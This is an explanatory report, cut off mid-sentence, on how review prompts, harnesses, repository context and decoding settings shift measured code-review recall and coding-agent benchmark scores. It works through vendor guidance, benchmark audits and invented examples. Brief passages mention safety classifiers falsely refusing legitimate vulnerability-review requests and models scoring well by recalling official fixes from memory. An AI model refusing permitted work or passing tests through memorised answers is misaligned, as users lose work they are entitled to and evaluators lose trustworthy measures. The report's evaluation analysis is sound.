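# How prompts, tools, repository context and decoding settings change measured code-review recall and coding-agent scores

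## What a code-review or coding-agent score measures

A code-review score is the share of known bugs that a language model reported in a set of code changes. A coding-agent score is the share of programming tasks that a model completed. Both scores usually appear beside the model's name, but they also depend on the instructions it received, the tools it could use, the part of the codebase it could see and how its work was graded.

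According to Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, Opus 4.8 finds bugs better than the company's earlier models and beat them in internal tests. But the share of bugs caught may fall when a developer puts it into a review setup tuned for an older model. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* repeats the warning for a later model.

Anthropic gives no figures for the drop. The nearest measurement is in *Claude Opus 5 review* (2026) by CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review. On about 100 known issues from open-source projects, Opus 5 at an extra-high effort setting caught 55.2%, against 61.1% for the mix of models that CodeRabbit had in production. Among the comments that CodeRabbit classed as actionable, a larger share of Opus 5's were right (39.3% against 35.2%). But Opus 5 also made about four times as many minor quibbles, and across all comments its share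 was lower (28.6% against 32.8%). The comparison is not clean, because the baseline combined several models and CodeRabbit scored the comments only after its own filters had run. The result for actionable comments still fits the same pattern, in which a newer model comments less, is right more often and catches fewer bugs.

### Pull requests, agents and harnesses

A developer who wants to change a shared program usually opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a set of edits into the codebase, with a title and a description. The diff shows which lines the edits add and remove. Reviewers read the diff and point out problems, and the author revises the edits. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) formally defines code review as a mapping from the pull request and the prior state of the code to a set of comments, each with a proposed fix. A finding is one problem that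 a reviewing model reports. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), each finding has a file path, a range of lines, a type, a severity and a description. Repository context is whatever the model can see of the codebase beyond the changed lines.

The simplest automated reviewer calls a model once, with the diff in the prompt, and gets review comments back. A coding agent calls the model in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for OpenAI's Codex. The software sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final message, which ends the loop, or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the output to the prompt and calls the model again. To fix a bug, an agent might open a file, edit it, run the tests, read the failure and edit again.

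The model only produces text. The harness, also called the scaffold, handles everything else in that loop. It is the software that supplies the model's prompt and tools, manages its context and determines when it stops. Before Codex passes on a user's request, it gives the model instructions written for that particular model, a list of tools, a description of its permissions and the name of the working folder. When a conversation grows past a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, so the harness also determines what remains in the model's context late in a long task.

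Harnesses differ a great deal. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that each gave the model between 0 and 37 tools, and that together they used seven strategies for shortening the context. Developers also retune harnesses as models change. Anthropic reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it cut over 80% of the standing instructions in its harness, Claude Code, for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests.

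Decoding settings, which control how the model generates text, include temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of each word), caps on output length, and reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before and between its actions). Limits on time, computing power and memory restrict what the agent can do. A benchmark scores a configuration, which is one model with one harness, prompt, set of tools, view of the repository, decoding settings and limits. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

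### Two kinds of test

Repair benchmarks run the code an agent writes to check that it works. SWE-bench, the best-known example, takes its tasks from resolved bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the agent receives the text of the report and the repository as it stood before the fix. Its code must then pass every test in two sets that it never sees. The first set contains tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and the second contains tests that already passed and must still pass. Terminal-Bench also uses tests to score agents, but it covers a wider range of command-line work, such as compiling code or training a model. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as having a written instruction, a self-contained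 computing environment, a set of tests and a reference solution.

Tests give a definite result, but they can fail a correct fix. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, all of which engineers had already screened, choosing ones that its o3 model did not solve consistently. It found material flaws in 59.4% of those 138. In one, the tests import a function by a name that does not appear in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, partly because of these flaws and partly because models could reproduce some of the official fixes from memory. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after judging about 30% of the Pro tasks broken. Tests can also be too easy to pass. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs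 would not be merged into main* (2026) found that the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed.

Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *CodeReviewBench* that review is harder to evaluate than code generation, mainly because a review comment, unlike a patch, can't be checked by running hidden tests. Benchmark builders therefore score the output against a list of known problems, which serves as the ground truth, as the tests do in a repair benchmark. To build such a list, Pereira and colleagues traced bugs from SWE-bench back to the pull requests that introduced them. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Code Review*, collected human reviewers' suggestions that had led the author to change the code. A judge, now usually another language model, then decides which findings match which known problems.

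The score depends on both the list of known problems and the judge. When Zhang and colleagues had the same 50 pull requests searched for problems several times, each pass found real problems that the previous one had missed. A reviewer can therefore lose marks for reporting a real problem that is not on the list.

Suppose the ground truth lists 10 bugs and a reviewer submits 8 findings. Five findings each match a different listed bug, and the other three match none.

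- Review recall is the share of known problems that the findings match: 5/10, or 50%.
- Precision is the share of findings that the scorer judges correct: 5/8, or 62.5%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to about 56%.

A reviewer can raise recall by flagging everything, or precision by flagging almost nothing, but F1 is low if either one is low. If one of the three unmatched findings is a real bug that the list omits, a scorer who checks findings on their merits will put precision at 6/8, or 75%, and recall will stay the same. The share of comments judged good can be much higher than the share of known bugs caught. Pereira and colleagues, who count any constructive comment as useful, rated 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, though the product caught only 8.1% of the known bugs.

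Repair tests usually report the pass rate, or pass@1, which is the share of tasks solved with one attempt each. An agent that solves 26 of 40 tasks has a pass rate of 65%. A rerun repeats the same configuration on the same tasks. It might also solve 26 tasks but include four flips, which are tasks whose result changed, with two going from pass to fail and two from fail to pass. This report gives differences between percentages in percentage points, or "points", so a rise from 50% to 55% is five points.

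### Recall as a chain of four links

A known bug adds to a reviewer's recall only if four things happen. The bug is in view, meaning that the model has the code it needs to notice the problem. The model recognises it as a problem. The model reports it, and the report survives any filter in the harness. Finally, the scorer matches the report to the entry in the ground truth. Recall is the product of four rates, each conditional on the step before:

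recall = P(in view) × P(recognised, if in view) × P(reported, if recognised) × P(matched, if reported)

Take an invented set of 100 known bugs.

| Link | Bugs remaining | Conditional rate | Settings that mainly act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In view | 80 of 100 | 0.80 | Repository context; tools for searching and opening files |
| Recognised | 60 of 80 | 0.75 | The model; reasoning effort; number of passes over the code |
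| Reported | 45 of 60 | 0.75 | The prompt's reporting threshold; filters after the model |
| Matched | 40 of 45 | 0.89 | The ground truth; the judge and its matching rule |

The product is 0.40, so measured recall is 40%. The model recognised half as many bugs again as the score gives it credit for.

The reporting threshold is how serious or certain a suspected problem must be before the reviewer reports it. Anthropic uses it to explain the puzzle of Opus 4.8: the newer model follows instructions such as "be conservative" more faithfully than its predecessors did, so it finds bugs but leaves out those below the threshold. In the invented case, suppose a better model recognises 70 of the 80 bugs in view, where the old one recognised 60. If it follows the prompt's cautious wording and reports only 36 of them, and the scorer matches 32, recall falls from 40% to 32% even though the new model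 is better at finding bugs. Precision would probably rise, since the withheld findings are likely to be the doubtful ones.

Anthropic says only that this is the likely cause, and a recall figure can't confirm it, because many different sets of four rates multiply to 0.32. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), a benchmark of multi-round code review, attributes the low recall of Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2 to conservative predictions. That may well be right, but a model that detects a bug and doesn't report it gets the same score as one that never detected it. Distinguishing the two requires reading the transcripts or running the model again with an instruction to report everything.

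The chain is a bookkeeping device, and a single setting can affect more than one of its links. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.8 uses tools substantially more at higher effort, so a setting that should act on recognition also shows the model more of the repository. The rates can also change with the mix of bugs. Showing the model the missing 20 bugs would raise recall to 50% if it handled them like the other 80, but bugs that depend on distant files may be harder to recognise even with those files open. Finally, the arithmetic assumes that the judge matches comments to bugs correctly. A lenient judge can credit a vague comment that happens to touch the right function, so that a bug the model never recognised counts as matched.

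The chain gives a set of upper limits on the score. If the context covers only 80 of 100 bugs, no model or prompt can legitimately score above 80%.

### Three readings of one score

People use the same kind of score to measure three things: what a model can do, how it behaves in a setup shared by all the models compared, and how well a finished product performs.

Finding out what a model can do requires elicitation, which means choosing prompts, tools and settings that let the model show its ability. As a measure of that ability, a score is closer to a lower bound than to an estimate, because a failure may only mean that nobody found the right setup. METR's agents could not revise their fixes after feedback, as a human developer would, so METR does not present the rejection of half the fixes as a fundamental limit on capability. High scores also need checking, because a model can score well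 by remembering the official fix.

Model comparisons more often use a common setup. SWE-bench's "Bash Only" leaderboard runs every model in the same agent (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*), and Terminal-Bench has a reference agent, Terminus 2, designed not to favour any particular model. Holding the harness fixed removes one explanation for a difference between two models, but it does not make the comparison neutral. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that developers may have trained a model on particular conventions for using tools, so one harness can suit it better than another. In the leaderboard entries they collected, Claude Opus 4.6 scored from 58.0% to 79.8% on Terminal-Bench, depending on the harness.

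The third reading treats the score as a measure of the product as shipped. The Terminal-Bench 3.0 results pair each model with a harness that people use. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 34.4% in Codex, and Fable 5 scores 33.8% in Claude Code. Somebody choosing between those two products can use the figures directly, but they are much weaker evidence about the models, because the rest of the setup differs too. A score for Gemini Code Assist can only be read as a product score, because Google does not disclose which model or harness it runs on.

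Code-review products also differ in which problems they are set to report. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a reviewer that uses several agents to look for bugs, filters out false alarms and ranks the remaining bugs by severity. Anthropic says that by default it looks for bugs that would break production, not for formatting problems or missing tests. In the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, only 31.8% of the listed problems concern how the program behaves; the rest are matters such as documentation and structure. A product with that default would have low recall on this benchmark even if it found every serious bug.

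A team that switched to Opus 4.8 without changing its old prompt would get fewer bugs reported, which is the drop Anthropic warns about. The lower score is the right one for that team's decision, but it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that the new model is worse at finding bugs.

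## Writing the review prompt and setting the bar for reporting

Anthropic's guide for Opus 4.8 gives three examples of wording that can lower a reviewer's recall: "only report high-severity issues," "be conservative" and "don't nitpick." Anthropic expects the additional missed bugs to be mostly lower-severity ones. It also says Opus 4.8 follows prompts most literally at lower effort levels, so such wording could reduce recall more at those levels.

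Instructions like these act on reporting, the third link in the chain, so their effect depends on how closely the model follows them. A team may have written "be conservative" for a model that partly ignored it, and kept the phrase because the number of comments was about right. A model that follows the phrase exactly will then apply a much higher bar than the earlier model did.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* repeats the warning almost word for word. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* omits it and describes the model's bug-finding recall as noticeably higher than that of Opus 4.8. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* also omits it and says that prompts written for Fable 5 should still work. These omissions are only weak evidence that the effect has gone away. Anthropic also says that a brief instruction is enough to steer most of Fable 5's behaviour, which if anything would make a leftover "be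 conservative" more powerful. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Fable 5.2, recommends assuming that any technique that names a model was measured on that model, and re-checking it before using it on another.

Wording can also lower recall on the Fable models by triggering a refusal. Fable 5 runs with safety classifiers that can block security-related requests, and Anthropic's claim about the model's recall excludes the areas those classifiers cover. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic permits searches for vulnerabilities in source code but warns that false refusals still occur. It advises asking whether a program has any bugs rather than whether it compiles without errors, because asking about compilation is more likely to trigger a false refusal. If an evaluator counts a refused review as a review with no findings, measured recall will drop for reasons unrelated to the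 reporting threshold or the model's skill at finding bugs.

### Reporting everything or naming the threshold

Anthropic recommends asking the model for every issue it finds, including minor and doubtful ones, with a confidence level and an estimated severity for each. A later step filters and ranks them. If the harness already has such a step, Anthropic advises saying so in the prompt and telling the model that its job at this stage is coverage. Otherwise both the model and the harness will filter. If the model leaves out 30% of the bugs it recognises and the later step drops 30% of the real bugs it receives, only 49% of the bugs the model recognised will be reported.

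Anthropic's own review product works this way, with a separate step that checks candidate findings against how the code behaves. This seems to conflict with the Opus 5 guide, in which Anthropic recommends removing instructions and harness steps that make the model verify its own work. Anthropic says Opus 5 already does this unprompted, so the extra steps waste tokens. But a step that filters review findings also sets the reporting threshold, so an evaluator who removes it as redundant changes what the benchmark measures.

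For teams that want the model to filter its own findings in a single pass, Anthropic suggests a concrete threshold instead of a word like "important". In its example, the model reports any bug that could cause incorrect behaviour, a failed test or a misleading result, but not pure matters of style or naming. The sample rules in Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* also make a severity label concrete, reserving "Important" for findings that would break behaviour, leak data or breach a policy.

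A benchmark's own prompt can be strict about what to report. The agent prompt in *AACR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of automated review, tells the model not to flag an issue unless it is certain the issue is real, and rules out anything that needs interpretation or judgment. Two models could recognise the same bugs and still score differently on that prompt because they differ in what they count as certain. The prompt's threshold also has to suit the ground truth. On a benchmark such as *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), where the ground truth is whatever human reviewers wrote, a prompt that asks only for bugs will lower a model's recall if the reviewers also commented on other things.

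Anthropic publishes no figures for either remedy, but both are plausible and easy to test on a sample of pull requests with known bugs, as Anthropic recommends.

### CodeRabbit's severity counts

Flores and Vijay (2026) compared Opus 4.8 with CodeRabbit's production mix of models at the time, testing it for the company on 100 open-source pull requests. Opus 4.8 reported 29 critical findings, down from 35 with the production mix, and 81 major ones, down from 119, while minor findings and nitpicks each roughly doubled. Their "working explanation", which is also Anthropic's, is that the model follows review instructions literally, so conservative prompts suppress recall more than they used to.

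The test can't establish that, because the reported comparison didn't vary the prompt. Flores and Vijay list dropping conservative language among the changes that made a measurable difference in their testing, but they give no numbers for it. The baseline was also a mix of models rather than an earlier Opus, so the result is weak evidence on whether Opus 4.8 follows such instructions more faithfully than its predecessors.

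Counts of findings also don't measure recall. Some of the 35 critical findings may have been false alarms or duplicates, and dropping those would improve the reviewer. Flores and Vijay's pass rate is closer to recall, because it is the share of pull requests on which the system raised the equivalent of what a senior reviewer would flag. It barely changed, at 61% against 62% for actionable comments and 72% against 68% for the full system, though a variant with less thinking did worse. A rerun alone might also change the number of critical findings by six, but the fall of 38 in major findings is harder to attribute to chance.

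The pattern of severities is the strongest reason to doubt this explanation. A model that strictly obeyed "only report high-severity issues" should drop its nitpicks first and its critical findings last, but Opus 4.8 did the reverse. Anthropic also expects precision to rise when a model withholds doubtful findings, yet it stayed at about 34% for actionable comments. The new configuration may instead have rated similar problems as less severe, which would move findings from "major" to "minor" without losing any bugs, or it may have missed more of the serious ones. CodeRabbit could separate these explanations by matching findings across the two runs and by running Opus 4.8 again without the conservative wording.

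### Tests that vary the wording

A controlled test would give the same model the same code and change only the sentence that sets the threshold for reporting. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) lays out a similar design for vulnerability detection. It keeps the code fixed and changes the surrounding text, for example by naming a prestigious author or reporting an earlier verdict, then compares recall and the false-alarm rate with those under a neutral instruction. The same design could measure the threshold's effect by using "report only bugs you are certain of" in one run and "report everything" in another.

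The closest results in code review change the bar for reporting along with something else. Pereira and colleagues compared a reviewer that reads the diff once with Reflexion, a method in which the model repeatedly critiques and revises its own review. Reflexion's first prompt tells the model to report only issues it is confident are real. The prompt for the later passes tells it to keep doubtful issues and to prefer reporting a potential bug over missing a real one. Across four models and three judges, Reflexion caught 2.9 to 12.6 percentage points more of the known bugs, and the share of useful comments also rose. But Reflexion also gives the model more chances to look at the code, which alone could explain the gain. Running the later passes with the first prompt's strict wording would show how much of the gain comes from the lower bar.

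*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the threshold, though for a different task, finding traces of an attack in system logs. In the conservative setup, only a rating of high suspicion counts as a reported attack. In the aggressive setup, a medium rating also counts. The aggressive setup was strictly worse for most models, which often caught no more attacks and raised more false alarms. GPT-5 was an exception on raw audit logs, where it almost always did better with the aggressive setup.

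That result limits how much Anthropic's remedy can help, because lowering the bar for reporting recovers only the problems that a model noticed but did not report. If few of those are real, the lower bar mainly adds false positives.

Wording can also affect whether a model recognizes a vulnerability. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) found that prompts naming particular types of vulnerability generally led to better detection than open-ended ones, and attributes this to the narrower search. Claude did best with the two specific prompts, but MiniMax did best with a general prompt and worst with one of the specific ones. For half of the models, the longest reports came from an open-ended prompt that the study labels "low effort", and one of Claude's reports from that prompt listed 48 findings. So a prompt can lead to more findings but worse detection. If recall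 rises after an evaluator rewrites a whole prompt, the evaluator can't assume that a change in the reporting threshold caused it.

### When a finding is worth reporting

OpenAI has published the most direct evidence on reporting instructions in code review. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) varied the guidelines they gave to the Codex reviewer. The strictest asked only for critical problems it was sure would break something, and the broadest asked for every finding it could offer. They found that higher recall came with lower precision. They plot this tradeoff but do not state in the text how many points of recall separate the two extremes, so the size of the effect is less clear than its direction.

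A new guideline moves a reviewer along its existing curve, while a better reviewer, such as one with a stronger model, has a better curve. Trębacz and colleagues report that GPT-5.1-Codex, with a special harness and access to the repository, had higher recall and precision than GPT-5. If a single pair of numbers shows higher precision and lower recall, either kind of change could be the cause.

To decide where on the curve a reviewer should sit, they propose reporting the findings that maximise this quantity:

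value = P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

C_saved is what the team saves when a correct finding reaches it, C_verification is the cost of having a person check the finding, and C_false alarm is the extra damage from a wrong one. Setting the value to zero and solving for the probability gives the lowest confidence at which a finding is worth reporting:

P(correct) > (C_verification + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm)

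Suppose checking a finding takes five minutes and a false alarm takes up another ten. These figures and the savings in the table are invented.

| Problem | Time saved if correct | Lowest confidence worth reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Bug that would corrupt data | 600 minutes | 15/610, or 2.5% |
| Ordinary bug | 60 minutes | 15/70, or 21% |
| Typo in a comment | 2 minutes | 15/12, or 125% |

No finding can be 125% likely to be correct, so the typo isn't worth reporting even when the model is certain of it. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about comments that are correct but only stylistic. A suspicion of data corruption, however, is worth five minutes of somebody's time even if it is probably wrong. Under this formula, "Only report issues you are certain about" is a poor rule because it suppresses uncertain but serious findings along with trivial ones. A filter needs both a confidence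 and a severity rating for each finding, and Anthropic suggests prompting for both. The calculation assumes that the confidence ratings are accurate, so that findings rated at 20% are right about a fifth of the time.

OpenAI set a high bar for reporting in its own product, accepting modestly lower recall in exchange for precision, reasoning that people stop using a noisy reviewer. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. For the automated checks it uses while training models to write code, OpenAI instead prioritizes catching as many mistakes as possible, since no person has to read the false alarms. The same review model could reasonably have very different recall in the two roles.

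CriticGPT, a model OpenAI presented in 2024 for critiquing code, was an early way to tune this trade-off. It generated many candidate critiques, and the score used to choose among them had an adjustable term that set how strongly to favour those that flagged more problems. Trębacz and colleagues say it shaped their methods, but consider it unsuitable for deployment because OpenAI designed it for simpler tasks.

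### Quotas

Some prompts specify how many findings to report instead of how important or certain a finding must be. For example, a benchmark prompt might ask a model that recognises every bug to report four to six issues in each of three pull requests.

| Known bugs in the pull request | Findings under the quota | Correct findings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 6 | 6 |

Without the quota, the model would have reported all 15 bugs with no false alarms. With it, recall and precision are both 12 out of 15, or 80%. The lower limit of four forced three false alarms on the first pull request, and the upper limit of six left three real bugs unreported in the last. The quota also hides differences between models, because one that recognised seven of the nine bugs in the last pull request would get the same score on it as one that recognised all nine.

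A cap on reported findings does less harm if it covers only trivial ones. Anthropic's sample rules limit each review to five nitpicks and have the model give only a count of the rest. This reduces noise without limiting serious findings, and an evaluator can see from the count how many nitpicks the model withheld.

Models may also stop early when nobody has set a limit. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested models on files containing one to nine vulnerabilities and found that recall fell as the number rose, in every language except Python. With nine in a file, models typically found three or four. On C code, Qwen2.5-32B found 70% of vulnerabilities when each file had one, 24% when each had three and 15% when each had nine. That is 0.7, 0.7 and 1.3 vulnerabilities per file, or roughly one however many the file contained. Its precision was perfect in all three cases, so false alarms were not taking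 the place of real findings. The study describes this as a tendency to give up after a few issues. The model may partly be failing to recognize the vulnerabilities, but the result looks a lot like a quota. A benchmark whose pull requests each contain one known bug would not reveal this pattern.

### Bugs lost between finding and delivery

Moving the filter out of the model's prompt does not remove the threshold, because the filter has its own. Kodus' *We ran 20 experiments to improve AI code review recall* shows what can then go wrong. Kodus sells an automated reviewer and the post promotes its engineering, although much of it describes failures. The company tested its system on 136 known bugs from five repositories. At first it scored only the posted comments, so it could not tell at which stage the system lost the missing bugs. It then also recorded the findings before the last filters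 and read the traces of individual reviews.

| Stage | How Kodus lost known bugs | Result of a fix, where Kodus gives one |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The model never raised the bug, often after reading the exact line | None; this was the largest unresolved group |
| Verification | A second check rejected findings that it could not confirm | Delivered recall roughly doubled in one comparison |
| Anchoring | The system could not attach the finding to a changed line, and discarded it | 11 more correct findings in one evaluation |
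| Severity filter | A faulty classifier rated ten findings "medium" when the cut-off was "high", so the user saw none | Not given |

The verifier also applied a strict reporting threshold, which caused the loss at verification. It treated uncertainty as evidence against a finding, and in one run it rejected seven serious findings, including a race condition. Kodus changed the rule so that the verifier can reject a finding only if it has a concrete reason to. The change also let more false alarms through.

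Kodus also tried having several verifiers vote on each finding. In one run, the vote cut correct findings by 37%, from 83 to 52, and false alarms by 46%, from 294 to 159. Precision rose only from 22% to 25%. Discarding findings at random would have removed equal shares of both, so the vote was only slightly better than chance at telling them apart. How well it works to report everything and filter later therefore depends on how well the filter separates correct findings from false alarms.

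*OpenCodeReview* (2026) presents a review harness of the same name, in which a separate module removes comments that the diff directly contradicts. Kodus adopted a similar rule. On 200 pull requests, the harness's best configuration had 33.9% precision and 20.0% recall. Claude Code had the highest recall in the comparison, 28.9%, but it produced 4,580 comments, about 23 per pull request, and only 7.2% of them were correct. *OpenCodeReview* credits its filter with keeping precision high without losing breadth. The harness's lower recall is evidence against the claim about breadth, and the harnesses differ in more than the filter, so the comparison can't show what the filter contributed.

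The Kodus account also suggests that the reporting threshold does not explain every fall in recall. In the largest group of misses, the model had the relevant code but missed the problem. In one case it traced a user-supplied URL to the Ruby function that opened it and discussed nearby security risks, but did not recognise that the function could make a network request. The prompt already named that type of vulnerability. Most of Kodus's other prompt changes, such as adding examples or asking the model to reconsider areas it might have missed, had no effect beyond the normal variation between runs.

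### Testing for a threshold effect

If recall falls after a change of model, an evaluator can check whether the reporting threshold is responsible by running both models with a strict prompt and a broad one. The two prompts should differ only in the sentences that set the threshold. The broad one should ask for a confidence rating with each finding. Effort, repository context, filters and judge should stay the same in all four runs.

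In a hypothetical test, 100 pull requests contain 100 known bugs, and each correct finding matches a different bug. Under the strict prompt, model A reports 100 findings, of which 50 are correct, and model B reports 50 findings, of which 40 are correct. B's recall is 10 points lower than A's, and its precision is 30 points higher. You can't tell from these figures which model is better at finding bugs.

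Under the broad prompt, A reports 140 findings with 56 correct, and B reports 160 with 72 correct. B recognised more of the bugs but also wrote more comments, so the evaluator sorts each model's findings from this prompt by confidence and counts the correct ones from the top.

| Findings kept, most confident first | Correct, model A | Correct, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 40 |
| 100 | 50 | 62 |
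| 140 | 56 | 70 |
| 160 | (A reported only 140) | 72 |

B has higher recall than A at every equal number of findings, for example 62% against 50% at one finding per pull request. B is also ahead at equal precision. At 50% precision, A reports 100 findings and has 50% recall, while B reports 140 and has 70% recall. The strict prompt lowered A's recall by 6 points (from 56% to 50%) and B's by 32 (from 72% to 40%), so it suppressed B's recall by 26 points more. If B had still been behind A on the broad prompt at equal numbers of findings, the evaluator would have had good reason to think that B was the worse reviewer on this set.

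Comparing models at the same number of findings is usually safer than comparing them at the same precision, because precision depends on how the judge treats real problems that the ground truth omits. Cutting both lists at the same stated confidence would be a mistake, since one model's 80% may mean the same as another's 60%. If the models give only ratings such as "high" and "medium", many findings will tie at the cutoff, and the evaluator can average the score over random orderings of the tied findings. Anyone picking a threshold for later use should choose it on some of the pull requests and report the score on the rest.

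The broad prompt may also make a model search harder, in which case part of the gain comes from recognizing more bugs, not just reporting more of them. Transcripts from the strict run, if the harness keeps them, can help separate the two effects. If model B discussed a bug but left it out of its review, the reporting threshold explains the miss. If the transcript doesn't mention the bug, the cause is unclear, since models don't write down everything they consider.

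*Bigger Isn't Always Better* compares two models that need this test. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 199 findings and matched 92 known bugs, with recall of 29.3% and precision of 48.6%. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported only 148 findings and matched 80, with recall of 24.8% and precision of 55.8%. To match as many bugs as Haiku with 199 findings, Sonnet would need 12 of its next 51 to be correct. That is about 24%, whereas more than half of its first 148 were correct. A broader prompt may well have produced those 12, but there is no way to know without running it.

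## Choosing how much of the repository the reviewer sees

A broader prompt recovers only the bugs that the model detected, and a model is unlikely to detect a bug without seeing the code that reveals it. An evaluator therefore has to decide what the model should see besides the changed lines. In published results, more context sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies tested different bugs and gave the model the extra code in different ways.

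### Where the evidence for a bug lies

A reviewer can spot some bugs from the diff alone. Kumar gives the example of new code that handles positive status values but not negative ones, which can also occur.

A reviewer needs the rest of the file to find other bugs. In one pull request from *AACR-Bench*, the author stopped a program from sending an ID with its messages but missed one type of message. The code for that type looks fine by itself, and a reviewer notices the omission by comparing it with the code for the other types.

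Some review comments require seeing another file. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (Sun, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a new function that deletes a test resource through the "v1alpha1" version of an interface. Another file in the same commit creates such resources through "v1beta1", and the human reviewer asked whether the new function should use that version too. DeepSeek-V3 suggested checking that the resource exists before deleting it when given only the changed lines, but pointed out the version mismatch when its prompt included the other file.

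Annotators for *AACR-Bench* judged that 754 of its 1,505 listed problems are visible in a single block of changed lines, 518 need the whole file and 233 need the wider repository. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents CRBugBench, a benchmark built from 1,000 review tasks in public repositories and 800 in two private repositories at one large company. In the public tasks, 46.1% of the bugs were visible in the diff, compared with only 22.8% in the company's tasks.

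The mix of visible and other bugs affects recall even when the reviewer can open every file. After adjusting for the model, the size of the change and other factors, Yang and colleagues estimate that the odds of catching a bug are 2.6 times as high if it is visible in the diff. A model that catches 50% of the other bugs would therefore catch about 72% of the visible ones. Its overall recall would be about 60% on the public mix and 55% on the company's, even though it catches each kind of bug at the same rate in both. The agents did as much as 25.5% worse on the company's code, and the difference in visibility explains about a fifth of that gap.

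These labels are imprecise. Kumar sorted whole pull requests by whether the human comments were attached to changed lines, but a comment on a changed line can depend on evidence in another file, as the version mismatch does. In *AACR-Bench*, models that saw only one block of changed lines and the pull request's title and description matched 18% to 43% of the problems labelled as needing the repository. This is partly because the benchmark counts the title and description as repository-level context. Models can also guess. If a model warns that a value might be null, and the value is sometimes null elsewhere in the code, the model gets credit for a bug it couldn't confirm.

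### Three packages of context

A program can choose code from the repository in advance and pack it into the prompt, or the harness can give the model tools to search and open files itself. Packing gives every model the same text, but the score then also depends on how well the program chose. Products such as Codex and Claude Code let the model fetch code, but two models with the same access may read quite different code.

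The main evidence against adding context comes from packing. Kumar collected 350 pull requests for SWE-PRBench and built three fixed packages for each.

| Package | Contents | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| A, "diff only" | Basic details, a model-written summary of the main changes, and the diff | 2,000 tokens |
| B | A, plus code from the changed files and, for some languages, a map of how settings reach the code | 2,200 tokens |
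| C | B, plus the outlines of tests | 2,500 tokens |

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Eight models reviewed each package in a single call, without tools. According to the abstract, they found 15% to 31% of human-flagged issues from the diff alone, but the lowest figure in the results table is 21%. The other columns below give a composite score, for which higher is better.

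| Model | Recall, A | Score, A | Score, B | Score, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.7% | 0.190 | 0.135 | 0.122 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.2% | 0.181 | 0.132 | 0.118 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.6% | 0.172 | 0.129 | 0.126 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30.5% | 0.170 | 0.125 | 0.135 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 0.134 | 0.110 | 0.090 |
| Mistral Small | 25.7% | 0.131 | 0.080 | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.093 |
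| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.3% | 0.088 | 0.071 | 0.065 |

Every model scored lower on B and C than on A, and Kumar advises developers to give reviewers only the diff. Both Mistral models did slightly better on C than on B, so his statement that every model got worse with each richer package isn't quite right.

The scores cover 100 of the 350 pull requests. Kumar chose 40 whose issues are visible in the diff, 40 that need the rest of the file and 20 that need other files. The paper reports the share of each type in the full set inconsistently, as 34%, 40% and 26% in the text but 66%, 21% and 12% in the tables. This doesn't change the results above, because the scored sample has fixed proportions, but it makes the results on a typical pull request hard to estimate.

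A bigger difficulty is that these results don't show the effect on recall, because Kumar gives recall only for package A. The composite score adds 0.40 times recall to smaller credits for precision and other qualities, then subtracts 0.25 times the share of fabricated comments, along with other penalties. Sonnet's score fell by 0.068 between A and C. Either a fall of 17 percentage points in recall or a rise of 27 percentage points in the share of fabricated comments would be enough to produce that drop. The real change was probably some mixture.

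### Why the richer packages did worse

Kumar attributes the decline to "attention dilution", in which models lose track of relevant material in long inputs. But 2,500 tokens is a short prompt, only about 500 more than package A. Kumar accepts that length alone can't be the cause and argues that the models fail to distinguish changed lines from unchanged ones when both appear together in the text. His best evidence is that Sonnet's score fell from 0.22 to 0.10 on pull requests that need the rest of the file when package B added code from the changed files. Its score hardly changed (0.18 to 0.19) on those with issues visible in the diff.

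So the added code hurt most where it should have helped, and that does need explaining. Kumar did not measure attention, though, and the way he built the packages suggests some more ordinary causes:

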